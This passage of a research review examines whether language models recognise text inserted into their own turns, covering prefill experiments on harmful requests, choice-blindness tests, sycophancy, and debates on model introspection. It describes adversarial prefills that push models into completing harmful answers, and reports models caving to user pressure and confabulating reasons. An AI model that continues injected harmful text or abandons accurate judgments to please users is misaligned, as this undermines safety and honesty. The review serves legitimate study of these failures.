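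Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (June 2026) investigated this problem in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, using ten open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave the models 1,085 harmful requests and inserted the opening of a compliant answer to each. After the model finished the answer, they asked it either "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" or "Did anyone tamper with your response?"

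When an inserted opening had changed whether the answer was safe, the models claimed on average that they had intended 25.3% of the answers, ranging from 5.9% for Qwen3-4B to 77.1% for Gemma-3-4B. A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model recognised the insertion, because it may also disown most of its own answers. On the same requests without an insertion, the ten models claimed only about 48% of their answers as intended, and Qwen3-4B claimed only 14.2%. Qwen3-14B distinguished the two far better, claiming 86.8% of its own answers and 12.7% of those with an inserted opening.

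Even Qwen3-14B may have been responding to harm rather than authorship, since its own answers to these requests were mostly refusals. Nguyen and colleagues took 6,767 replies in which models disowned an answer and sorted them by the reason given. Llama models most often cited their policies (51.1%), Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety protocols (53.1%), and Qwen models most often said only that they had not intended the answer (53.6%). Across all three families, the most common kind of reason was an explicit reference to policy or safety, given in about 41% of the replies.

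Inserting harmless text is a better test, because a model that recognises foreign text should disown it even when it is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models this way, using openings unrelated to the request. The table shows how often each model said it had meant its answer, across all requests.

| Model | No insertion | Harmful insertion | Harmless insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
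| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

The two Qwen models claimed harmless insertions as readily as their own answers, so they had apparently disowned the harmful ones because they were harmful. The Gemma models disowned harmless insertions even more often than harmful ones. They may have recognised that the text was not theirs, or they may have called it an accident for the good reason that it did not answer the question.

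Nguyen and colleagues also took six of the models and removed an internal pattern linked to refusing requests. These models then claimed harmful insertions and their own answers at almost the same rate. This supports the idea that the models had disowned harmful insertions through the same mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests, although removing random patterns also reduced the difference in several models. In the concept-injection experiments by Macar and colleagues, removing a similar pattern made a model much better at reporting injections. Disowning harmful text and noticing an injected concept therefore seem to be different abilities.

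When Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether it had meant its answers, it disowned more than half of those with harmful insertions, but when they asked about tampering, it denied it 99.9% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B denied tampering in 97.5% of cases without an insertion and 83.4% of cases with one. For Gemma-3-12B, the corresponding figures were 88.3% and 70.9%.

A person who misspeaks could truthfully say both "I didn't mean it" and "nobody tampered with it." Qwen3-14B seems to treat an inserted answer as its own slip, much as typists took the blame for errors that the computer had inserted. "Did you mean it?" is therefore a poor test of authorship, because a model can reject an answer without judging whether somebody else wrote part of it.

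Training the models to answer that question correctly did not solve the problem. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B claimed its own answers 20.7 percentage points more often than answers with harmful insertions. The most effective training method raised this difference to 67.0 points, but the corresponding difference on the question about tampering fell from 12.7 points to zero. The model had improved on the question it was trained to answer, but not at recognising inserted text. Most of the nine models that Nguyen and colleagues trained also became more likely to continue a harmful answer when somebody had inserted its opening.

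## Choice blindness tests on language models

Suppose a language model compares two answers, A and B, and says that B is better. To test whether the model would defend a choice it didn't make, as people often do, an experimenter can tell it that it chose A while leaving its real answer in the conversation. She can also replace B with A in the model's own turn, or delete the choice and see how the model behaves without it.

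| Test | What the model's turn shows | Equivalent with cards |
|---|---|---|
| False attribution | B, while the user says it was A | The experimenter names the wrong face while the chosen card lies face up on the table |
| Replacement | A | The experimenter hands over the wrong card |
| Hiding | No choice | The experimenter asks about the choice without showing a card |

Replacing the model's answer is the closest test to the card trick, in which only the participant's memory could contradict the card in her hand. After the replacement, the model's turn also shows the wrong choice, and the only trace of its original choice is in the activations at earlier tokens, which may still encode a leaning towards B. In a false attribution test, the model can read its original answer, so it doesn't need that trace. Hiding the answer gives the model no wrong choice to accept, but can show how much its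 behaviour depends on seeing its original choice.

For a language model, replacing its answer is the same as inserting an answer it never gave. So when Wang and colleagues wrote an opposing preference into an earlier turn, they were in effect running replacement tests.

Even a model that knew exactly how likely it had been to give each answer should accept many replacements as its own, because it should expect swaps to be rare. Suppose a model chooses B over A, the experimenter replaces B with A, and the model expects a swap in one of every 1,000 conversations. If it gave B a probability of 0.6, then on seeing A in its turn it should put the chance of a swap at 0.15%. If it gave B a probability of 0.99, the chance rises to only 9%. A fair test therefore needs questions that the model answers the same way nearly every time, and preferably a warning that swaps can happen.

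### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu ran a false attribution test on fifteen models from eight companies, using 200 pairs of AI answers per condition. Each model picked the better answer and explained why. If the model had picked B, for example, the user then replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A," and asked what made A stronger. In a control condition, the user said the same thing but named the answer the model had picked.

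Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, and a second model classified 4.2% of them differently, so the lowest of these six rates may partly reflect classification errors.

In one conversation, DeepSeek-V3 rejected answer A as "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user told the model it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear, and criticised B for going off on a confusing tangent. The model may have confabulated, like a person defending a face they didn't choose, or it may have kept track of its choice and argued for A because the user had asked for A's strengths. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants likewise knowingly made up reasons for the wrong picture. Wu did not ask the models afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, so the test cannot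 distinguish a mistaken belief from cooperation.

### Is detection only text matching?

Wu repeated the test with the first answer reduced to a single letter, without the model's written reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Four of the fifteen models accepted significantly more false attributions, one accepted fewer, and six still caught nearly all of them. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching rather than self-monitoring.

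The first half of this conclusion does not follow from the bare-letter condition. A model could still have caught the error by comparing the "B" in its own turn with the "A" in the user's. If anything, a single letter is easier to match than a paragraph. DeepSeek-R1 may instead have deferred to the user more often because its earlier turn contained no argument for B. Wu had also removed the private reasoning that this model writes before answering, which left it with even less to support its choice.

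Wu is more convincing in arguing that a correction doesn't demonstrate self-monitoring, since any reader of the conversation could see which answer the model had picked. The test also cannot show that self-monitoring is absent, because a model capable of it could correct the false claim without using it. An experimenter could learn more by repeating the test with the first choice labelled as another model's. If the model corrected the false claim equally often in both versions, reading the conversation would be enough to explain the corrections.

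In another condition, the user correctly stated what the model had chosen, but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. (Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had combined this pressure with a false attribution.) These models changed their judgment when the user disagreed, without mistaking their earlier choice for another. This is *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's views. Some of this deference may be sensible, since the researchers who built the dataset agreed with its human annotators on only about 63% of the pairs.

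Wu also reports that models accepted more false attributions when their preference was weak, as the experiments on people would suggest. However, Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human annotators' choice. That measures how conventional the preference was, and a model can strongly prefer an unpopular choice.

### Hiding the answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, with two options each. The researchers measured the model's confidence directly, from the probabilities it gave to each option. In a second prompt, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced the answer's letter with "xx" and told the model they had done so. They also gave it advice from an invented second model,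 with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The model then gave a final answer.

The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first one.

| Condition | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes listed in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
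| First answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When the model's answer was visible and nobody opposed it, the model never changed it. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in that option by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the letter added no information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

A model that cannot see its first answer cannot deliberately repeat it, so the rates for hidden answers do not measure changes of mind in the ordinary sense. A model that gives one of two options a probability of 0.8 and answers twice independently will contradict itself 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if its view has not changed.

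The last row of the table avoids this problem. The first answer was visible, but the prompt said that another model had given it, so the model was no more likely to keep it than when it was hidden. An answer's influence therefore depends on whose it appears to be as well as on its presence in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to *choice-supportive bias*, people's tendency to favour an option because they believe they chose it. This bias could help explain why a model would stand by a replacement answer, which also appears to be its own.

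Opposing advice had the reverse effect on confidence. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its first answer and $a$ the adviser's accuracy. After the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of:

$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

If a model is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should drop to about 63%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it to about 37%, enough to reverse its answer. Agreement from the adviser moved its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models too responsive to disagreement, which would also fit Wu's results under pressure.

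### Replacing the answer

Kumaran and colleagues included one replacement test to check whether the model was just copying its visible answer. They asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question easy enough for the model to answer correctly every time, and then replaced the answer in the model's turn with the wrong one. The model switched from this wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its correct answer in place.

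The model kept a plainly wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, though some of these may reflect the invented adviser's influence. Its corrections do not show that it recognised the swap. It could have worked out the right answer again from the question and treated the wrong one as its own mistake, much as some speakers in Lind and colleagues' study corrected a word they had never said. Kumaran and colleagues did not ask the model whether it had given the wrong answer or why, so they measured how often it resisted the swap but not whether it detected it.

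In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) recorded how eight models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented each dilemma again, hid the model's real answer, and told it that it had previously given a different number. In other trials, they attributed the same number to the user or to another AI. The number generally influenced the models more when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

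This comparison holds the position constant, so it is good evidence that apparent authorship matters. But it has a serious weakness as a test of choice blindness, because the model had no record of its first answer and no reason to distrust the user. The model was therefore more like a person who has forgotten her choice than one who is choice-blind.

Models also agree less with the user when the user's position is far from their own. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, the prompt correctly stated the model's earlier position and then argued for a different one. The models' average answers moved 30% to 50% of the way to positions one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way to positions four or more points away. Distance seems to have made less difference to people in the moral survey, who often missed reversals of even their most extreme answers. But those participants thought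 the reversed answers were their own, whereas the models were told their actual position and given an argument against it.

### Opinions after writing an essay

Some choice blindness experiments found that people's later attitudes moved towards an answer they had not given. A related method, *induced compliance*, has people argue for a position they do not hold and then measures their opinion. According to *cognitive dissonance* theory, people change their belief to reduce the discomfort of having acted against it. The change is usually larger when they think they chose to write the argument.

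Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, one about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four questions after being told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In a first study of 150 conversations, its ratings moved strongly towards the essay's position.

A second study of 900 conversations varied whether the model seemed to have a choice. Half of the prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. The others said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations.

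| Essay | Ordered | Apparently free choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Compared with the control essays, the positive shift was 0.95 when the model was ordered to write and 1.24 when it appeared to have a choice, and the negative shifts were 0.81 and 1.09. Apparent choice made the effect about a third larger, but most of the effect occurred without it. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain this increase. They interpret the increase as a functional analogue of human selfhood, without claiming that the model is conscious. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that they confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

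Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of asking the model to write it. The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay, so a text can influence the model even if the model neither wrote it nor treated it as its own. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, an answer consisting only of a letter lost its influence when it was attributed to another model, but an essay contains arguments and facts that can affect a later answer whoever wrote them.

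This criticism explains most of the shift but not the extra third, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between orders and apparent choice. They argue that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's output in unexpected ways. The two kinds of prompt differed in more than the offer of a choice, since only one included an explanation of which essay would be more useful. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human and offer new data against the criticism. In *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), Lehr also said that the mechanism was unknown and that other models might behave differently.

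The experiment shows that text in a conversation can shift a model's later opinions, and perhaps that the shift depends on how the prompt describes the model's role in producing the text. Even if apparent choice has a real effect, this is not choice blindness, because GPT-4o had written the essay and nobody misled it about which essay was its own.

### What would the model have said?

A model that cannot see its original answer might still work out what it would have said. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, tested this informally with ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. Schwitzgebel asked each model for its favourite animal in ten fresh chats, and they chose the octopus 37 times out of 40.

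In twelve new chats, Schwitzgebel asked the models for their second-favourite animal first. They said "octopus" in eleven. When he then asked for their favourite, they chose crows, ravens or the crow family in eight of the twelve. In the ten chats where the octopus was second and something else was first, he asked whether they would have chosen the octopus if asked for their favourite first. The answer was always no or probably not. Grok said the crow had been its "solid #1 for a long time" and put the chance of answering "octopus" at zero.

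One could object that "you" doesn't refer to the same speaker in every conversation. If each conversation creates a new speaker, the one that ranks crows first may be right about itself. Schwitzgebel replies that such a speaker should have said that a different question would have produced a speaker that preferred octopuses, but none of them said this.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in a controlled experiment. They gave 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B with and without the person's race and gender, so they knew what each model would have said without those details. They measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" against "no".

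| Prompt | Average distance from the true blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender given, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "What would you have decided if you didn't know?" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Same scenario with the details removed, placed in the model's own turn | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Asking the models to imagine that they didn't know a fact moved their answers further from those they would have given without knowing it. People have similar trouble estimating what they would have thought before they learned a fact. With a language model, unlike a person, software can put the question to a fresh copy that has never seen the fact. When Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for this, the models mostly accepted the copy's decision.

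Models can be trained to report such influences, but their reports remain imperfect. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes models trained to report whether a suggestion had changed their answer, and compares those reports with the answers the models give without the suggestion. In 2,121 responses, the models missed a real influence 197 times and reported a nonexistent one 142 times. False reports of influence were more common when the model's own answer was unstable. When the suggestion had made no difference, the model falsely reported an influence 40% of the time if it gave the same answer in three of four repeats, and 16% of the time if it gave the same answer in all four.

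These experiments bear on the wider argument about self-knowledge that began with Nisbett and Wilson, but they do not demonstrate choice blindness because nobody swapped an answer. Grok's account of its long-standing love of crows confidently described a preference that the order of the questions had produced. It also shows why it is hard for a model to catch a replacement by reasoning aloud, since an answer already in the conversation changes the model's estimate of what it would have said.

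### Which results resemble human choice blindness?

A choice blindness test must give the model a false record of its choice and hide the real one. Wu's experiment doesn't meet this condition because the model could still see its real choice. A model that accepted the false attribution resembles a person who goes along with the experimenter, agreeing that she chose the left-hand face while looking at a form on which she marked the right-hand one. Correcting the attribution required only the ability to read the earlier choice.

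The closest match to a choice blindness test is in Wang and colleagues' study of prefills, where they replaced the model's earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 had stable preferences on these questions, yet it rarely disowned a turn that opposed them and usually kept the inserted choice. When it switched to the private nook, it also gave a motive for the inserted first answer. People in choice blindness experiments invent motives in much the same way, but usually to defend the swapped choice.

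The resemblance to human choice blindness is in behaviour, and the evidence for it is mainly a forced answer about authorship and a few examples of explanations. A proper counterpart to the card experiment would replace an answer the model strongly preferred, ask the model to explain the substituted answer, and only then ask whether that answer was its own. Raters who did not know which answers were real could compare the explanations, as they did for the faces. The experimenters should also repeat every conversation with the substituted answer attributed to another model. If the model defended the answer just as readily, its defence could not be attributed to the false record of its own choice, because it would be defending whatever answer the conversation contained.

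## Where the comparison between people and language models fails

A language model can store a prediction of its next word and later compare it with the word in the transcript. According to the comparator model, people do something similar when they move. The argument that both rely on the same mechanism has four premises:

1. People recognise their own actions by comparing what happens with a prediction made from the motor command.
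2. Language models recognise their own text by comparing it with predictions they made before it appeared.
3. Both kinds of prediction carry the same kind of information about who acted.
4. In both cases, "I did that" is a judgment that a subject makes about itself.

The premise that people judge agency by comparison is only partly true, because they also use their goals, prior thoughts and what they see afterwards. The argument could be defended by claiming only that comparison is one of several methods people use, but its conclusion would then be weaker, because models would share only that one method.

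The evidence about models is narrower. Changing stored activations changed whether Claude Opus 4.1 accepted inserted words as its own, and whether Llama-3.1-70B accepted prefills, but many other models accept almost anything placed in their turn. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey argues that a model must somehow estimate how likely it was to have produced a word, but it could do this by recomputing the probability. Still, an ability can exist without being used reliably, as with typists who registered errors that they then denied making.

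The comparison fails more seriously on the information that the predictions carry.

### Commands and forecasts

An efference copy exists only if the motor system has issued a command. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient's motor system issues no command, so there is no copy. A copy is therefore evidence about what caused a movement, even before the brain checks the prediction it makes from that copy.

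A language model predicts the next word even in a user's message, so the fact that it made a prediction isn't evidence of who wrote the next word. The model can only check how well the word fits the prediction, and a word can fit well no matter who wrote it.

The best reply is that an efference copy can mislead people too. Sato and Yasuda's participants said they had produced tones that the computer had played by itself, because the tones came when they expected them. An efference copy shows that a command went out, not that it caused the observed effect. If an experimenter could create a false efference copy in someone's brain, that person would presumably feel that she had moved.

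But the experimenter would have to create that copy separately, because moving someone's finger does not produce one. Inserting a word into a transcript needs no extra step, because the model processes the inserted word exactly as it would if it had sampled the word itself.

### Same text, same activations

This follows from how a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes its activations. At each token, they depend on the model's fixed weights, the token itself and the activations at earlier tokens. The first token therefore determines the first set of activations, the first two tokens determine the second set, and so on. If $x$ is all the text the model receives, including role labels, and $\theta$ is its weights, then the activations are:

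$$h = f_\theta(x)$$

Sampling happens outside this calculation, and the model receives the chosen token but no sign that a random draw took place. An inserted token arrives in the same way, so the author does not appear anywhere in the formula. Once the text is known, the activations add no information about who wrote it:

$$P(\text{model wrote it} \mid x, h) = P(\text{model wrote it} \mid x)$$

In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues note that companies running a model can discard its stored activations and recompute them from the text, with no difference from the model's point of view. Discarding the activations would destroy any record of authorship they held separately from the text.

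The inserted-word experiment is consistent with this argument, because Lindsey's injections produced activations that the text alone would not have. In an ordinary conversation, stored activations indicate only how likely the text was.

The missing information can cause a model to make mistakes. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how a model that acts by predicting the next action can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose a model learns from records of experts who knew which of two boxes held a prize and always opened that box. The model has no information about where the prize is and happens to choose the left box. If it treats this choice like an expert's, it will put the probability that the prize is on the left at 100%, when it is still 50%.

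*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains the error as a confusion between two probabilities. If $\theta$ now stands for the location of the prize and $a$ for the choice of a box, they are:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\theta \mid do(a))$$

The first probability treats the choice as evidence about the prize, while the second treats it as an *intervention*, something the model itself brought about, which reveals nothing about the prize. If an expert had inserted the word "left" into the model's turn, the first probability would be the right one to use. What the model should conclude from the word therefore depends on who chose it.

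*Shaking the foundations* proposes training models to treat their own actions as interventions and everything else as evidence. Role labels could help a chat model make this distinction, but a prefill has the same label as the model's own words. Software could instead mark each token as sampled or inserted, which would give the model something much closer to an efference copy.

### How much can the text reveal?

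Without such a mark, a model has to judge authorship by how much more likely the text is to have come from itself than from someone else. Let $p$ be the probability the model gave each token and $q$ the probability that another source would have given it. For a message $x$ that follows a conversation $c$, the log-likelihood ratio is:

$$\Lambda = \ln \frac{P(x \mid \text{model})}{P(x \mid \text{other source})} = \sum_t \big[\ln p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t}) - \ln q(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})\big]$$

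The total is positive when the evidence favours the model as the writer and negative when it favours another source. Multiplying the odds that the model wrote the message, before seeing it, by $e^\Lambda$ gives the odds after seeing it.

Suppose a user asks a model for the first word that comes to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting. The model gives "frame" a probability of 0.4 and "bread" a probability of 0.00001. The table shows how much each word reveals about the reply's source, assuming the model and another source were equally likely to have written it.

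| Word and possible other source | $p$ | $q$ | $\Lambda$ | Probability that the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bread", from an experimenter picking at random from 1,000 words | 0.00001 | 0.001 | −4.6 | 1% |
| "Frame", from a person giving a sensible answer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 67% |
| "Frame", from another copy of the model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 50% |

"Bread" is evidence that the model didn't write the reply, because the experimenter was 100 times more likely than the model to produce it. But if the model's prior probability of an inserted reply had been 1%, the probability that it wrote "bread" would still be about 50%. "Frame" is weak evidence that the model wrote the reply, because a person might easily have said it too.

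In the last row, the limiting case, someone runs the same model on the same conversation and pastes in the result, so $p$ and $q$ are equal for every token. The ratio is then zero regardless of the text's content or length, and neither the model nor anyone else can do better than guess from how common insertions are. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the pasted text is still foreign.

Research on detecting AI-written essays sets a similar limit for sources that are nearly alike. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) measures the difference between two sources by their *total variation distance*, $TV$, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. Suppose a detector sees one text from each source and has to say which is which. Its chance of being right is at most:

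$$\frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

For a distance of 0.1, the formula gives 59.5%. It was meant for human and machine writing, but it applies to any two sources, including a language model and someone who imitates it.

A small difference between two sources can be easier to detect in a longer text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that with more independent samples, the distance between two different sources approaches its maximum of 1 exponentially fast. If each token of the model's own writing adds 0.05 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, 100 tokens add about 5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 150. A model could therefore recognise a paragraph as its own even if no single word identified the author. More text would not help if the two sources produced every text with the same probability.

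A model rarely has information about who might have inserted a text, so it lacks a value for $q$. It could instead check how surprising the text is. Its own tokens should on average be only as surprising as the entropy of its predictions implies, so a long run of more surprising tokens suggests that the text was inserted. G. and Lindsey found that the median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B on its own chat replies was only 0.02, about the entropy when one token has a probability of 99.7%. Most departures from the model's own wording should therefore stand out, but a second copy of the model would usually write almost the same reply.

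Using this shortcut, a model could mistake a skilled imitator's text for its own if the text had the expected amount of surprise. It could also fail to recognise its own reply if sampling had picked several unlikely words.

### Removed reasoning and other exceptions

The argument from identical text assumes the model has received the same text throughout. Many current models write private reasoning before they answer, and chat software often removes it before the next turn. The model then has to judge its earlier answer without the reasoning that led to it.

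Suppose a model multiplies two long numbers in its private reasoning. With the working available, it gives the correct product a probability of 0.99. After the software removes the working, the model might give the same digits a probability of 0.01, so its own answer now looks like something it would rarely write.

If the software keeps a model's private reasoning, the model can compare its reply with that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with a decision to say "frame" and the reply contains "bread" instead, the model has good evidence that something went wrong. But the reasoning is also text, so someone who can edit it can falsify this evidence.

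*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows that models cannot reliably stick to a secret choice when the reasoning that contained it disappears. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the other player guesses its letters. Suppose the visible letters fit both "game" and "cake", and the player guesses "g". The correct reply is yes if the word is "game" and no if it is "cake". A host that has only the public transcript must give each reply the same probability whichever word it chose, so it cannot reliably give the correct one.

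The researchers tested four open models in 50 games each. After four turns, they copied the conversation, asked the model in one copy to reveal its secret word, and asked it in the others about five words that fitted the clues. Without their earlier reasoning, the models confirmed the revealed word and no other in 2% to 12% of games. When the software kept all of their private reasoning, they did so in 82% to 98%. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, keeping the reasoning helped less consistently, and one model reached only 16%.

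The result that Baldelli and colleagues call an impossibility theorem applies only if different secrets can go with the same transcript. A host that always chose "apple", for example, could play consistently without any private memory. A language model can therefore keep an intention between turns if the visible text determines that intention. G. and Lindsey's model, which had largely settled on a food before it answered, may have had such an intention.

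The same text can also have different activations if a developer switches to another version of the model mid-conversation or edits the activations directly. If software removed the model's private reasoning but kept the activations computed from it, those activations could contain information missing from the text. None of these exceptions gives a standard model a general record of which words it sampled.

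### Can a model judge its text better than an outsider?

The strongest reply to the argument from identical text is that information can be useful even if someone could in principle work it out from the text. A long sum fully determines its answer, but having the answer saves a lot of work. Similarly, a stored forecast saves a model from recomputing what it would have said.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defines introspection as learning about one's internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, a model that uses its stored forecasts could introspect even though the text fully determines its activations, because an outsider with a different model would have to guess those forecasts from the style of the writing.

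The model has less of an advantage over an outsider who can run the same model, because that person could make every forecast from the transcript with about as much computation. The definition of introspection does not allow third parties special knowledge, so whether the model still counts as introspecting depends on whether having a copy of it counts as such knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that models have an advantage with their own text. G. and Lindsey had five models read replies written by all five, and each model had the lowest entropy on its own replies. The advantage was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and largest in those with about 70 billion. This suggests that models have information about their own habits, but lower entropy does not mean that a model can report who wrote a text.

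A less favourable result comes from experiments on *temperature*, a setting that makes the sampling software pick unlikely tokens more or less often. Temperature resembles authorship because it affects which token appears without affecting the forecast before it. A model that compared its text with its stored forecasts should estimate the temperature well. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that models judged it from the style of the text, and that another model given the same prompt and text did just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

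Even a real advantage would not show that a model remembers writing anything. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can gain privileged access by simulating its own response. For example, a model asked whether its next word would begin with a vowel could work out the word and check its first letter. It would use information that outsiders lack without representing any of its own mental states.

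A model could judge authorship in the same way, by working out what it would have written and comparing that with the transcript. This would give it useful knowledge of what it tends to write, but it would still lack information about what caused the particular text. An efference copy, by contrast, carries information about what a person did on a particular occasion.

### Rereading, chance and learned reports

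A person's memory of a choice fades, but a model can reread its earlier answer word for word, which makes some tests much easier for models. When Wu's models corrected a user who had misreported the models' choice, their original answer was still in the conversation.

The model's record is also easier to falsify completely. In the card experiment, at least one participant remembered something about the face she had picked despite the swap. If a developer replaces a model's answer and the software recomputes the activations, no trace of the original remains. The earlier text may still make the original answer more likely than the replacement, but that would be true even if the model had never given it.

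Chance also plays a different role in language models than in people. If a model gives "pizza" a probability of 0.6 and "haggis" 0.4, and the software randomly picks "haggis", there is no earlier decision to write "haggis" that the model could check against.

One could reply that human choices are partly random too, and that assistant models often give one next word nearly all the probability. Developers can also remove chance by always taking the most likely token. If the model has information about this setting, it can identify any other token as an insertion, unless rounding errors have changed the ranking. But someone else could also have inserted the most likely token.

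People and models also learn in different ways to recognise what they produce. Sato and Yasuda's participants learned which tone each button produced by pressing the buttons. G. and Lindsey compared successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model's lower entropy on its own text first appeared after training on example conversations, and only in the assistant turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended it to the same text in a user's turn or without role labels. Neither stage required the model to learn from text it had just produced, whereas a motor forward model has to learn what the body's own commands do.

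Models are also trained on many human descriptions of intentions and mistakes. Lindsey warns that this gives them a "playbook" for sounding introspective. A model that outputs "Sorry, that was an accident" may be continuing the conversation as a person would, without checking any record of what it intended.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) compares language models' reports about their internal states to a recording of someone saying that it is raining. The sentence may be true, but the recording is not evidence of today's weather. Similarly, a report is evidence of an internal state only if that state helped to produce it. Šekrst traced what models say about themselves to their training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appeared in the 383 billion tokens used to train one family of small models, but appeared 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example conversations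 used to train another.

The second family's answers also depended heavily on the prompt. A model with about a billion parameters denied being conscious 58.8% of the time when asked plainly, and 92.0% of the time when first told that it had no inner life.

This evidence concerns consciousness in small models, and Šekrst acknowledges that people also learn how to talk about feelings. We cannot infer from where someone learned a phrase what causes them to use it on a particular occasion. The experiments that changed a model's activations without changing the text provide some of the evidence Šekrst asks for, applied to authorship, because the model's verdict about who wrote the text changed with its internal state. Most of the other tests do not distinguish a report grounded in the model's internal state from a learned phrase.

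### Is there a subject to report on?

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection requires more than a reliable link between internal states and reports. Introspection takes time, so the subject who reports a state has to be the one who was in it. According to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a person continues to exist through psychological connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs, that have the right kind of cause. Zakharova finds nothing comparable in language models. Each step of a conversation is a separate computation, perhaps in a different data centre, and only a written record connects the steps.

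On this view, a chatbot's reports about itself resemble the diary of a fictional character, which may be full of convincing self-examination even though the character does not exist. A novel's author does have a mind, but Zakharova doubts that there is any mind behind a language model's text.

vgel and colleagues offer a partial reply. Stored activations persist within a conversation, and a model can use information from them that never appeared in its words. The transcript is therefore not the only thing that connects one step to the next. But because software can rebuild the activations from the text, a critic could say that they are only a worked-out form of the written record. Parfit's theory does not settle whether this counts as the right kind of cause.

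A second reply is to use a weaker definition of introspection that does not require a lasting subject. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Zakharova objects that accounts of this kind are too broad, because a smart heating system monitors its states and reports them to its owner without introspecting.

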